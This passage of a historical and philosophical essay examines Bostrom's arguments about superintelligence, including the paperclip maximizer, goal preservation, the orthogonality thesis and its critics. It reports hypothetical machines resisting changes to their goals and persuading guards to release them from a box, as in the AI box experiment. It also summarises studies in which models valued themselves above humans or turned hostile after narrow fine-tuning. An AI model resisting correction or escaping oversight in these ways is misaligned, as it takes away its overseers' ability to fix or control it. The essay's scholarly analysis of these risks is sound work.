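That makes it the earliest of his publications on superintelligence with direct evidence of refereeing. The evidence that this scrutiny was independent is weaker, because Bostrom had co-founded the journal and Hanson had looked for referees on the list where Bostrom had been discussing these ideas for years.

Readers would not guess any of this from the journal's name, and that was partly the intention. Walker (2001), in *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, announced the new name on 19 July 2001. Four days later he explained that he had started the change for "PR considerations", and that the name was one of Bostrom's suggestions. Walker had recently given papers on transhumanist subjects to the Canadian Philosophical Association, carefully avoiding the word "transhumanism". When he used it in private conversations afterwards, people's eyes glazed over. A friend at Toronto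 had asked him whether transhumanists dress in women's clothing. (The journal's own history dates this change of name to November 2004, but Walker's messages show that it happened three years earlier.)

Bostrom presented an early version of the paper in Palo Alto in April 2001, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Eric Drexler had co-founded to prepare the world for nanotechnology. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a note on the institute's website, Bostrom calls the paper a "beefed-up version" of the talk and wonders whether it could become a Foresight white paper. The audience may partly explain why nanotechnology comes first among the bangs and gets much more space than superintelligence.

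The acknowledgements name a more mixed group. Bostrom thanks Hanson and Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, for comments. He mentions discussions with Bill Joy, a co-founder of the Silicon Valley company Sun Microsystems, whose 2000 article in *Wired* had warned about some of the same technologies. He also thanks several philosophers, including Peter Singer and John Leslie, who had written a book on human extinction. The published paper gives Bostrom's address as Yale's philosophy department, where he was teaching. The copy on his website gives an Oxford address, as does his copy of the 1998 forecast.

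### Motives that need not be human

The 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, makes a more philosophical argument, though Bostrom calls it a "cartoonish sketch". He spends much of it warning against imagining a superintelligence as a very clever person. People are rarely willing slaves, he says, but a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its supergoal and no wish to rebel. It could also want something "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible.

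A machine need not come to resent its masters, as robots do in films, because resentment is a human trait that programmers could leave out. That is reassuring, but programmers could also leave out kindness, which is alarming.

Later in the paper, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing a machine's goals and ends up with a paperclip maker. The machine turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom doesn't spell out why, but a machine designed to make as many paperclips as possible can always use more material.

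This shows only that such a machine is possible, and Bostrom gives little argument for that beyond saying it "seems perfectly possible". The possibility is enough to challenge anyone who thinks that high intelligence would make a machine good, but it doesn't show that dangerous goals are likely. Programmers would be trying to build something useful, not picking a goal at random, and would presumably test the machine first. To show that disaster is likely, Bostrom would need to explain why they would still get the goal wrong and why a small error would be nearly as bad as a large one. He begins to do this when he says that a machine could also create a "false utopia", a world that looks desirable to us now but has permanently lost something essential to human flourishing.

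Bostrom also suggests that the programmers could ask the superintelligence to work out what people would want if they had thought about it for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence. The programmers would then not need to describe a good future in detail themselves. But this helps only if the machine's original goals already lead it to answer honestly and act on the answer, so the programmers still have to get those goals right.

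He recommends the goal of "friendliness", a term he takes from Yudkowsky. He leaves its exact meaning open, but thinks that all humans and probably many other sentient creatures should get a significant share of the benefits. One of his worries is that the people who build or pay for the machine will make it serve only themselves.

### Why a machine would keep its goal

Bostrom then argues that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will stay friendly, or at least will not deliberately make itself unfriendly. He calls the point "elementary". If you care about someone, you don't want to turn into a person who would hurt them. More generally, an agent judges its options by the goals it has when it chooses. If its top goal is X, and wanting Y instead would make X less likely, it has a reason not to change its goal.

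Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips expects to make a million of them if it keeps that goal, and a thousand if it changes its goal to making staples. Its goal is still paperclips when it decides, so it gives no value to the staples it could make and keeps its goal.

Bostrom admits that this need not apply to people. Humans have competing drives that come and go, and may not have a top goal at all. The argument applies to a machine with "a definite, declarative goal-structure", one in which the top goal is written explicitly and everything else the machine does serves it. He concludes that people should build superintelligence with such a structure.

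Bostrom also says only that it is "generally" irrational for an agent to change its top goal, and there are clear exceptions. For example, a machine that wants paperclips should agree to stop wanting them if a rival offers to make a billion in return and the machine trusts the offer. Such cases would probably be rare, but they could be more common in a world where several powerful machines bargain with one another.

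A more practical problem is that a superintelligence could damage its own goal by accident. Bostrom expects it to improve its own source code, and each change could introduce such an error. It would want to avoid these errors and would be better than people at checking its work, but it could still miss some.

It is fairly clear what counts as a paperclip, but much less clear what counts as friendliness. As the machine learned more about the world, it might go on pursuing "friendliness" while its idea of friendliness moved away from what its designers had meant. Bostrom's argument doesn't rule this out, because the machine would be reinterpreting its goal rather than choosing to replace it.

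If the argument is correct, a machine with the wrong goal would protect it as firmly as a friendly machine would protect the right one. Bostrom says the paperclip maker would resist any change to its goal "with all its might". His recommended design would make success more secure but also make a mistake much harder to correct. He doesn't discuss whether it might be better to build a machine that lets people change its goals, at least until they are confident the goals are right.

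Today's leading AI systems don't have the structure Bostrom describes, because their developers train large neural networks rather than write a top goal into the program. Their goals could still be stable, but his argument doesn't directly apply to them.

### Why the first superintelligence might be unstoppable

A machine with a bad goal would be much less dangerous if people could switch it off. Bostrom thinks they might not be able to, because the first superintelligence would plan better than anyone else and could invent new technologies, including weapons. It might have no rivals, in which case it could kill other agents, persuade them, or block their attempts to interfere.

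This depends heavily on speed. If several groups reached superintelligence at about the same time, none of their machines would automatically be unrivalled. Bostrom says the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence may take "a matter of days rather than years", because reaching human level seems much harder than going on from there. He offers very little evidence for this. He was less sure about runaway progress in his *Futures* article, published the same year.

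He also considers whether people could keep the machine on an isolated computer and communicate with it only by text. He thinks it might persuade its handlers to let it out, and cites "preliminary experimental evidence" from Yudkowsky's AI box experiment. In 2002 Yudkowsky twice played an AI in a text conversation with a volunteer guard, and both guards agreed to release him. He kept the conversations private, so nobody else can check how he persuaded them. Two volunteers with little at stake are weak evidence of how trained staff would behave when guarding a dangerous machine. On the other hand, a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

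### "With great care, as soon as possible"

Despite these dangers, Bostrom recommends building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because that seems to be the way to minimise the overall risk.

One reason is that he thinks superintelligence could help to eliminate disease, poverty and ageing. But his main argument is about the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. If superintelligence is feasible, he says, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so people will have to face its risks. If it comes before advanced nanotechnology, it can help to protect them from nanotechnology. Otherwise, they have to survive nanotechnology without that help and then face superintelligence as well.

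As an invented example, suppose superintelligence has a 30% chance of causing an existential disaster whenever it arrives. Suppose also that nanotechnology has a 10% chance if it comes first, but almost none if superintelligence is already there to help. Humanity's chance of survival is then about 70% if superintelligence comes first and 63% (0.9 × 0.7) if nanotechnology does.

This assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If people used the extra years to reduce its risk from 30% to 20%, the chance of survival with nanotechnology first would be 72% (0.9 × 0.8), and waiting would be slightly better. With these numbers, delay is worthwhile if it brings the risk from superintelligence below about 22%. Bostrom's phrase "with great care" suggests that he knew care could reduce the risk, but he doesn't say how much delay that would justify.

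In the 2002 paper, Bostrom makes the same argument about the order of technologies, but includes an exception that he leaves out in 2003. He says it might be better for nanotechnology to come first if it was important to reach superintelligence by copying human minds into computers, because nanotechnology would make the copying much easier.

### Bostrom's later views on timing

More than twenty years later, Bostrom was still writing about when to build superintelligence, and he thought it might be close. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, reports that Bostrom told the London *Standard* he was impressed by the speed of recent progress and thought the world was on track towards human-level AI.

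In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. A dying patient might reasonably accept a high risk of death in surgery that a healthy person would be foolish to take. Everyone alive today will eventually die without a great medical advance, which he thinks superintelligence could bring. So he finds that people now alive should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe.

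His simplest model compares life expectancies. If people would live L more years without superintelligence and M more years with it, and the chance that it kills everyone is p, then launching it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − p) × M is greater than L. Under Bostrom's assumptions, this holds for p as high as 97%, which implies that survivors would live roughly 33 times as long as they would without it. He doesn't think this makes a 97% risk acceptable, because the simple model leaves out too much. His more complicated models allow for progress in safety and for the possibility that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. They can also give extra weight to the people who are worst off, which strengthens the case for speed.

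In *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom found that for many of the values he tried, the best plan was to move quickly until the technology was ready and then pause briefly before using it fully. His slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

This is close to what he recommended in 2003, but for a different reason. In 2003 he wanted to minimise the overall risk to humanity, whereas *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) covers only the interests of people who are already alive. They have a strong reason to hurry, because most of them will be dead within a century anyway. Any safety gained from a long delay would mostly benefit people who haven't been born yet. When he posted the paper online, he explained that he had planned to cover the risk to humanity as well, but had put it off for future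 work that "might never get done". He has also said he isn't arguing that only the interests of living people matter.

Bostrom had already raised this idea in a footnote to the 2002 paper. He noted that about 150,000 people die every day, and that this could count as part of an existential disaster if a good future has to include the people alive now. He said this condition raised a deep problem about value, which he didn't try to solve.

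In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads the 2026 paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That is a little unfair, because the paper recommends a pause, although a short and late one. But Häggström has recognized that Bostrom, though famous for warning about superintelligence, has repeatedly argued for building it fairly soon, which people often miss.

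### A conference in Baden-Baden

The 2003 paper comes from InterSymp 2003, the fifteenth International Conference on Systems Research, Informatics and Cybernetics, held in Baden-Baden, Germany, from 28 July to 2 August. Bostrom says it appeared in the second volume of *Cognitive, Emotive and Ethical Aspects of Decision Making*, a collection about humans and AI that Iva Smit and others edited. The International Institute of Advanced Studies in Systems Research and Cybernetics published the volume and organised the conference.

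It is unclear how the organisers selected papers, or whether any referee read Bostrom's paper in full, so it is safer not to call it peer-reviewed. The institute's reputation is hard to assess, but neither it nor its conference was an established place to publish moral philosophy. The version on his website has several errors that a careful editor would have caught, including one in the first sentence ("is any intellect that is vastly outperforms"). He describes that version as slightly revised, however, so the errors are weak evidence of how well the printed volume was edited.

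The volume's subject did suit the paper. Smit later worked on machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically, and in 2008 published an article with Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, two of the field's best-known early writers, on building moral faculties into machines. In 2003, a paper about the values of machines that didn't exist yet had few obvious academic outlets. The *Review of Contemporary Philosophy* reprinted Bostrom's paper in 2006, when it had been free on his website for about three years.

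### The ten references

The 2003 paper cites ten works:

- **Two by Bostrom himself.** He uses the 1998 forecast for his definition of superintelligence and the 2002 paper for other existential risks.
- **Eric Drexler, *Engines of Creation* (1986).** This popular book introduced many readers to nanotechnology.
- **Robert Freitas, *Nanomedicine* (1999).** Bostrom cites it for the idea that tiny machines could stop and reverse ageing.
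- **Robin Hanson and others, "A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept" (1998).** It appeared in *Extropy Online*, the Extropy Institute's web magazine.
- **Ray Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999).** Kurzweil was an inventor who wrote popular books predicting rapid technological progress.
- **Hans Moravec, *Robot* (1999).** Oxford University Press published it in New York.
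- **Vernor Vinge, "The Coming Technological Singularity" (1993).** Vinge was a mathematician and science-fiction writer, and his essay came out in the *Whole Earth Review*, a Californian magazine.
- **Two by Eliezer Yudkowsky.** One is a web page about the AI box experiment, and the other is *Creating Friendly AI*, which was on the Singularity Institute's website.

None of these is an article in a philosophy journal. Bostrom had little philosophy about superintelligence to cite, but philosophers since David Hume had argued about whether reason alone can tell anyone what to want, and about whether a person could see that something was right and feel no motive to do it. Bostrom takes a side in that debate, without mentioning it, when he claims that a superintelligence could want only paperclips.

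Bostrom's 2002 paper has 104 references, including articles in *Mind*, *Synthese* and *Erkenntnis* and books by David Lewis and John Rawls. He cites the philosophers on subjects such as probability, the doomsday argument and ethics. But for the entry on superintelligence, he cites eight works, all by Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil, Hanson, Yudkowsky or Bostrom himself. Two of Moravec's books were published by university presses, Harvard's and Oxford's, but he was a roboticist and wrote them for general readers.

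Surprisingly, the 2003 list omits I. J. Good. Bostrom says, without mentioning Good, that superintelligence may be "the last invention humans ever need to make", which is almost exactly what Good wrote in 1965.

The list shows that Bostrom drew heavily on transhumanists and futurists, and less on Silicon Valley. Drexler's Foresight Institute was based there, but Moravec worked in Pittsburgh, Kurzweil in Massachusetts and Vinge in San Diego. Hanson had moved to Virginia, and the Singularity Institute had not yet moved to Silicon Valley.

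### Who first thought of the paperclips

For years people credited the paperclip example to Bostrom, but Yudkowsky believes it was his. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the web forum Yudkowsky founded, now says he mentioned it first. Earlier versions credited first Bostrom's 2003 paper and then conversations between the two men in about 2003.

The earliest known use of the paperclip example is in Yudkowsky's message to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003, which described hostile AIs with no humanlike qualities, only "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He didn't explain the example or present it as new. Bostrom's paper seems to have gone online more than four months later, between 29 July and 5 August, because an archived copy of his home page from the first date doesn't link to it and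 a copy from the second does.

These dates show who first used the example in public, as far as anyone knows, but not who thought of it first. Authors usually submit conference papers months in advance, so Bostrom may have written his before March, and Yudkowsky could have seen a draft or heard the example from him. Bostrom could also have got it from Yudkowsky, since he read the list and cites two of Yudkowsky's works in the paper. Coincidence is possible but seems less likely, because the two men knew each other's work and paperclips are an odd thing for both to choose. Yudkowsky remembers sending an even earlier message and in 2023 offered $200 to anyone who could find it. People who have searched the archives haven't found one.

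The two men also disagree about what the example means. In Bostrom's paper, the programmers design the goal system badly. Yudkowsky has since said he meant a different failure, in which people try to give the AI one goal but its internal workings produce another that looks completely arbitrary to humans. He now prefers to talk about tiny molecular squiggles, because paperclips make people think of a factory owner's careless instructions. His short 2003 message doesn't explain how the AI came to want paperclips, so it can't confirm that he meant this at the time.

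The two failures need different remedies. Choosing the goal more carefully would help with Bostrom's version but not with Yudkowsky's, where the machine never acquires the goal that people chose.

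## The 2012 paper's claim that intelligence and goals are independent

In 2003 Bostrom offered hardly any argument that a superintelligence could have making paperclips as its only goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) provides one by defending what he calls the orthogonality thesis, which is roughly that a mind's intelligence does not determine its goals. This is the second of the four steps in his argument for the danger of superintelligence. In the rest of the paper, he argues that machines with very different goals would still tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals.

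The paper claims that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and he has in mind a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, where every point is a possible agent.

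The "more or less" covers some exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. It might also lack the processing power to connect the goal to its decisions, in which case it would hardly have the goal at all. A clever mind that badly wanted to be stupid, and could rewrite itself, would probably soon make itself less intelligent.

Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute, defends the thesis at length in *General Purpose Intelligence* but says that, "taken literally", it is false. He adds more exceptions. One is goals that depend on how clever the agent is, such as wanting to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. Another is goals so complicated that the agent would need twenty years to check what they were. These exceptions matter little for Bostrom's purposes, because he is worried about very clever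 machines with simple goals.

Before stating the thesis, Bostrom repeats his earlier warning against assuming that other minds are like ours. Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the slapstick comedian, seem about as different as two people can be, but their brains would look almost identical side by side. An alien would probably be stranger than either, though evolution would have given it some familiar concerns, such as food and injury. An AI need not care about any of these, and its only goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

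Today's AI systems learn from vast amounts of human writing, and they may pick up human motives along with knowledge. Bostrom was not considering such systems, but he does allow that a computer copy of a particular person's brain might inherit that person's motives.

### Possible, likely and easy

The thesis is only about which agents are possible. In a footnote, Bostrom explains that almost any combination of intelligence and final goal is logically possible, but that it may not be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. He also doesn't claim that all combinations are equally likely. A very tall person can weigh less than a short one, but knowing a stranger's height still helps in guessing their weight. Similarly, intelligence and good values could go together in most of the machines people actually build, even if one is possible without the other.

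Bostrom goes a little beyond the thesis when he writes that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal than one with human-like values. For example, he says a machine devoted to calculating the digits of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. That was a reasonable guess when people expected programmers to write a machine's goals by hand, since nobody knows how to write down human values. It is less clear for systems that learn from examples. The claim also needs its own argument, because showing that an AI could have a particular goal doesn't show how easy it would be to build.

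The possibility claim still has a modest use. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes the thesis to mean roughly that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses people who worry about AI of, when challenged, defending the claim that unfriendly AI is theoretically possible, then talking as if it were likely or even certain. It also blames misleading language in the early papers. Bostrom's footnote is a fairly good defence against this charge, though few readers look at footnotes.

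*Orthogonality Thesis*, a wiki entry Yudkowsky edited with others, describes a stronger form of the thesis, in which an intelligent agent that pursues a strange goal is no harder to create than the goal is to pursue. Suppose an alien offered people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. They would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same planning. The example is good evidence that planning doesn't depend on why one wants the result, but it doesn't explain how a mind would come to want paperclips.

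### Hume on belief and desire

An obvious objection is that a superintelligence would learn what is good and therefore want to do it. But the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If I believe it is raining, I will take an umbrella only if I want to stay dry. On this view, a machine could believe that killing people is wrong and carry on killing them, because it had no desire to avoid doing wrong.

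Many philosophers think Hume was mistaken, so it would be risky for Bostrom to rely on him. Bostrom gives three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could still be true:

1. **A stronger desire could win.** Perhaps beliefs can motivate by themselves, but an agent with a strong enough desire for something else would still pursue that.
2. **The machine might never form the belief.** Perhaps some beliefs motivate everyone who holds them, but a mind could be extremely intelligent without acquiring them.
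3. **The machine might not have beliefs or desires at all.** Its design could be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to either, even though it steers the world very effectively towards some goal.

The first of these is the most convincing, because people are often like this. Many smokers sincerely believe they ought to stop but keep smoking. The second is harder to accept for a machine that outdoes people in practically every field, since it would have to miss the very thing the objector expects it to understand. The third is difficult to assess, though chess programs lend it modest support, since they beat every human player without having beliefs in any ordinary sense. Bostrom needs only one of the three to work, so an objector has to refute all three as well as Hume.

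### Parfit's man and the meaning of "intelligence"

Another objection is that some goals are irrational, and a superintelligence would be too rational to have them. The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, and when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this indifference to future Tuesdays was irrational. If he was right, wanting to turn the world into paperclips might be irrational too.

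Bostrom doesn't take a side on whether Parfit's man is irrational. He says the man need not be unintelligent, because he could still be superb at working out how to get what he wants. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He argues similarly about morality. Even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, a machine could lack whatever faculty it takes to understand them fully and still be an excellent planner.

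In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen replies that the man is a poor planner even by Bostrom's standard. He borrows the character Hortense from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense is also indifferent to future Tuesdays, so she books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. But she knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so to carry out her plan she would have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks she seems more like someone whose goals change twice a week than like one agent with an odd goal.

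The point about Hortense is good, but it doesn't apply to the paperclip maker, whose goal is the same every day of the week. If that goal is irrational, it must be for some other reason.

Because Bostrom defines intelligence as planning skill, he doesn't have to settle old disputes about reason and morality, and he can concentrate on what a machine would be able to do. A machine that could outwit everyone would be no less dangerous if a philosopher refused to call it fully rational.

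But the definition also makes the thesis less impressive. If intelligence is just skill at reaching goals, it is hardly surprising that it can serve almost any goal. The thesis is nearly true by definition, so most of the argument still has to be made elsewhere. It isn't quite true by definition because a mind might be unable to become a good planner without, say, wanting to know the truth. Bostrom's 2003 definition of superintelligence included wisdom and social skills, and it isn't obvious that a mind with all of those could still have almost any goal.

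### Does the argument use two kinds of intelligence?

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), by Michael Cannon and Vincent Müller, who had run the survey of AI forecasts with Bostrom, bases its objection on this gap. The paper reduces the case for danger to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon accept both, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, the broad kind that people have. The orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. The conclusion doesn't follow if the two premises use the word in different senses.

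Müller and Cannon illustrate this with game-playing programs. A program that knows only the chessboard is harmless, however well it plays, because it never thinks about its power supply or its opponent's psychology. To become dangerous, it would have to think beyond the game and notice that it can't win if someone turns it off. But a person who thinks beyond a game can also ask whether winning matters, and might let a child win. Müller and Cannon imagine a much-improved Go program and list the thoughts it can have in the usual account, such as robbing a bank to bribe its opponent. They then list thoughts it never seems to have, such as that some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no principled reason why it could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

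Häggström (2021) argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that planning skill is enough for both premises. A superintelligent machine can consider whether some things matter more than winning, but it has no reason to agree that they do, because it would judge what matters by the goal it already has. It can also consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence stops it from believing that.

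This reply relies on Bostrom's 2003 argument that a machine would keep its goal, and that argument has critics too. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that giving up a goal is not a failure to take the necessary means to any goal the agent has, presumably because by then the agent no longer has the old one. If that is correct, dropping a goal need not be a failure of planning. But that wouldn't show that a machine was likely to drop its goal, let alone replace it with a better one.

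The Swedish biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maker couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems is a worthier goal, and switch. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would never really have had the goal of making paperclips, only the goal of making them until it found something worthier. He concedes that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

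Müller and Cannon still haven't explained why reflection would lead a machine to human values. As they point out, people do reflect on their goals and change them, but people start with many competing desires and can use some to criticise the others. A machine with a single goal would have nothing else to judge it by. They also concede that a highly capable machine with merely instrumental intelligence could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage. They don't think such a machine would be superintelligent, but the concession still grants much of what Bostrom wanted to show.

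### Would a superintelligence discover moral truth and follow it?

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will agree about them. An AI that was a genuine moral agent would then follow the moral truth, whether or not its designers wanted it to.

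Häggström points out that moral realism alone would not ensure that a superintelligent machine acts rightly. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to find out what is right, and knowing it would have to make the agent do it. He calls the combination of these claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and admits that it would defeat most of his own argument. He is sceptical of it but thinks it deserves some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. Even if the claims were true, they might not protect humans. If the moral truth were that only pleasure matters, a machine that followed it might replace human beings with something that could feel more pleasure.

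Internalism is the claim that moral judgements motivate the people who make them. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) reports that in a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of those who work on the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism. In the same group, 41% favoured internalism and 45% favoured its opposite. If realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27% would hold both views. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

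Dung argues that even the strongest internalism wouldn't help. He imagines a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives good advice, but feels no inclination to do what is right. Internalists usually don't deny that someone could behave like this. They say that the professor isn't sincerely making moral judgements, or doesn't fully understand the words. Internalism is therefore a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and it doesn't predict what an intelligent being will do. If a superintelligence announced that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist could conclude only that it hadn't meant what it said.

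A realist could reply that the machine would lack some knowledge, and that a superintelligence shouldn't. But they would then need to show that this gap made the machine worse at planning. The philosopher Peter Railton comes closest to showing this, in work that Dung discusses. Railton suggests that the abilities to respond properly to evidence and to ethical considerations may have a common root, so that a mind couldn't fully develop one without the other. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence.

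Dung answers that being good at moral reasoning is different from caring about the result. That is true, but it answers the claim that a superintelligence must be moral better than it answers Railton's suggestion that it probably would be. Dung accepts that Railton's suggestion and the orthogonality thesis could both be true. If they were, the case for danger would be much weaker.

### Petersen's argument from learning a goal

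Petersen also thinks a superintelligence might turn out to be ethical, but he doesn't assume that there are moral truths for it to find. He begins by noting, as Bostrom accepts, that nobody can write out a complicated goal in full. Even "make paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, and whether paperclips count if they are too small to hold paper or if there is no paper left to hold. A programmer couldn't answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

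It is hard to see how anyone could learn a final goal. If a machine corrects its goal by some further standard, that standard looks like its real goal, but without a standard it is just changing its goal at random. Petersen's solution is coherence, meaning that the machine would try to make its beliefs and possible goals fit together as well as they can, without treating any of them as beyond question. He compares this with the way people gradually work out what they really want.

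Petersen goes on to argue that a machine that can copy and rewrite itself has no sharp boundary between itself and its successors, and will want them to share its goals. By the same reasoning, it should see itself as the successor of the people who built it and take account of what they wanted. They would want paperclips that somebody could use, so it would leave some people alive to use them. Its designers are connected to other people in similar ways, so it would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is more or less what ethics is.

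Petersen's argument is weakest where it moves from successors to predecessors. A machine has a reason to make its successors share its goals, because this will help it achieve them, but it has no such reason to adopt its makers' goals. Petersen acknowledges that he added this step to Bostrom's principles. He also mentions the objection that a perfectly coherent Caligula could set out to maximise suffering, and he concedes that his argument would not apply to a machine with a simple, precisely specified goal. He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%. Dung's reply to the realists doesn't address this argument, because Petersen doesn't rely on the claim that knowing what is right makes an agent do it.

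### Armstrong's direct defence

Bostrom mostly answers objections to the thesis, while Armstrong argues for it directly. He starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent that is the best possible at collecting whatever reward it is given. Nobody could build AIXI, because no computer could carry out its calculations. But suppose something like it had an arbitrary goal and tried to design a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue that goal. If it succeeded, that machine would be possible, even though its designer isn't.

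Someone who denies the thesis therefore has to say that for some goals even this designer would fail, and so would a human society that badly wanted to build such a machine, even with huge resources and a million years to work on it. As Armstrong says, these consequences all follow from the claim that no efficient machine could have the goal, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence. He lists them to show how strong that claim is.

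To show that people could build such machines, Bostrom points out that human goals already range from those of saints to those of serial killers. Threats can widen that range, since a person held at gunpoint might work hard at almost anything without becoming less intelligent. In principle, programmers could build a machine in which one part forces another to pursue a goal.

Bostrom's best argument is about what he calls an oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose somebody connects an oracle to a human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The AI asks the oracle which of its options would produce the most paperclips, and takes that one. Together they amount to a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips. Any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions. An opponent who says that a superintelligence would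 be too moral to answer the AI would have to explain why nobody could ever put that ability to another use.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* complains that Armstrong attacks too easy a target, the claim that every superintelligence people built would end up with one of a small set of goals. This isn't entirely fair, because Armstrong also considers the weaker claim that large categories of goals would be out of reach, and admits that his arguments work less well against it. But he says little about a third view, the one a sensible opponent is most likely to hold, that builders would usually get a fairly decent machine. He tells designers to take the thesis mainly as a warning that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals.

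### What training does to goals

Several recent critics accept that strange combinations of intelligence and goals are possible but disagree about which ones will occur. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because intelligence evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so what they learn depends on what they need. A forum post, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, argues that when agents compete, those whose goals lead them to gain intelligence and keep their options open will tend to win. The post concludes that the result will probably be the pursuit of intelligence itself, rather than human morality or paperclips. If these arguments about how minds come to exist are right, they narrow the range of goals to expect, though the outcome predicted by the second is not reassuring.

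Dung thinks that AI training gives some support to the thesis. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, and developers reward it for some results. They can train it to excel at earning almost any reward they choose, even a meaningless one. For example, some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by going round in circles forever. But Dung leaves open whether training on just any reward could produce a wide range of complex abilities. He also treats the reward as determining the system's goal, which is doubtful because training can produce a goal that nobody chose.

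Experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots, are more informative about this. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as being given a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these and asked which outcome they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever came first.

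The more capable models had firmer and more consistent preferences. The researchers looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%.

So training does seem to tie ability to one feature of a model's values, their consistency. This doesn't count against the orthogonality thesis, because a perfectly consistent set of preferences could still put paperclips first. It doesn't show that capable models have good values either. Mazeika and colleagues found cases in which models valued themselves above humans, despite their developers' efforts to control what they say. The main weakness of this evidence is that the models only answered questions about imaginary outcomes, and they might act differently when something was at stake.

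A second line of research is about what else changes when developers teach a model something narrow. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how this research began. Researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as advice to electrocute oneself, and called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

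Domingues and colleagues wanted to measure the problem more carefully. They trained each of eight models separately on 13 sets of examples known to cause it, which produced 104 trained models. They tested these on 3,202 questions and tasks covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. They left out test items on the same subject as the training, since a model trained to give bad medical advice will give more of it. They also measured ability separately, so that a model that had merely got worse at everything wouldn't look malicious.

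For 12 of the 13 sets, the researchers trained comparison models on the same questions with good answers. These models showed almost none of the effect, so the bad answers caused it, not the subject of the questions. Two models trained on bad answers could misbehave about equally often overall but in very different ways. The study is limited because the researchers trained each model only once on each set, and some of the eight behaviours, such as making up facts, aren't obviously goals.

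These results fit the orthogonality thesis quite well, because the same starting model could end up with different values depending on the answers it learned from. They are evidence against a separate idea, that developers can teach a model a skill without changing its values.

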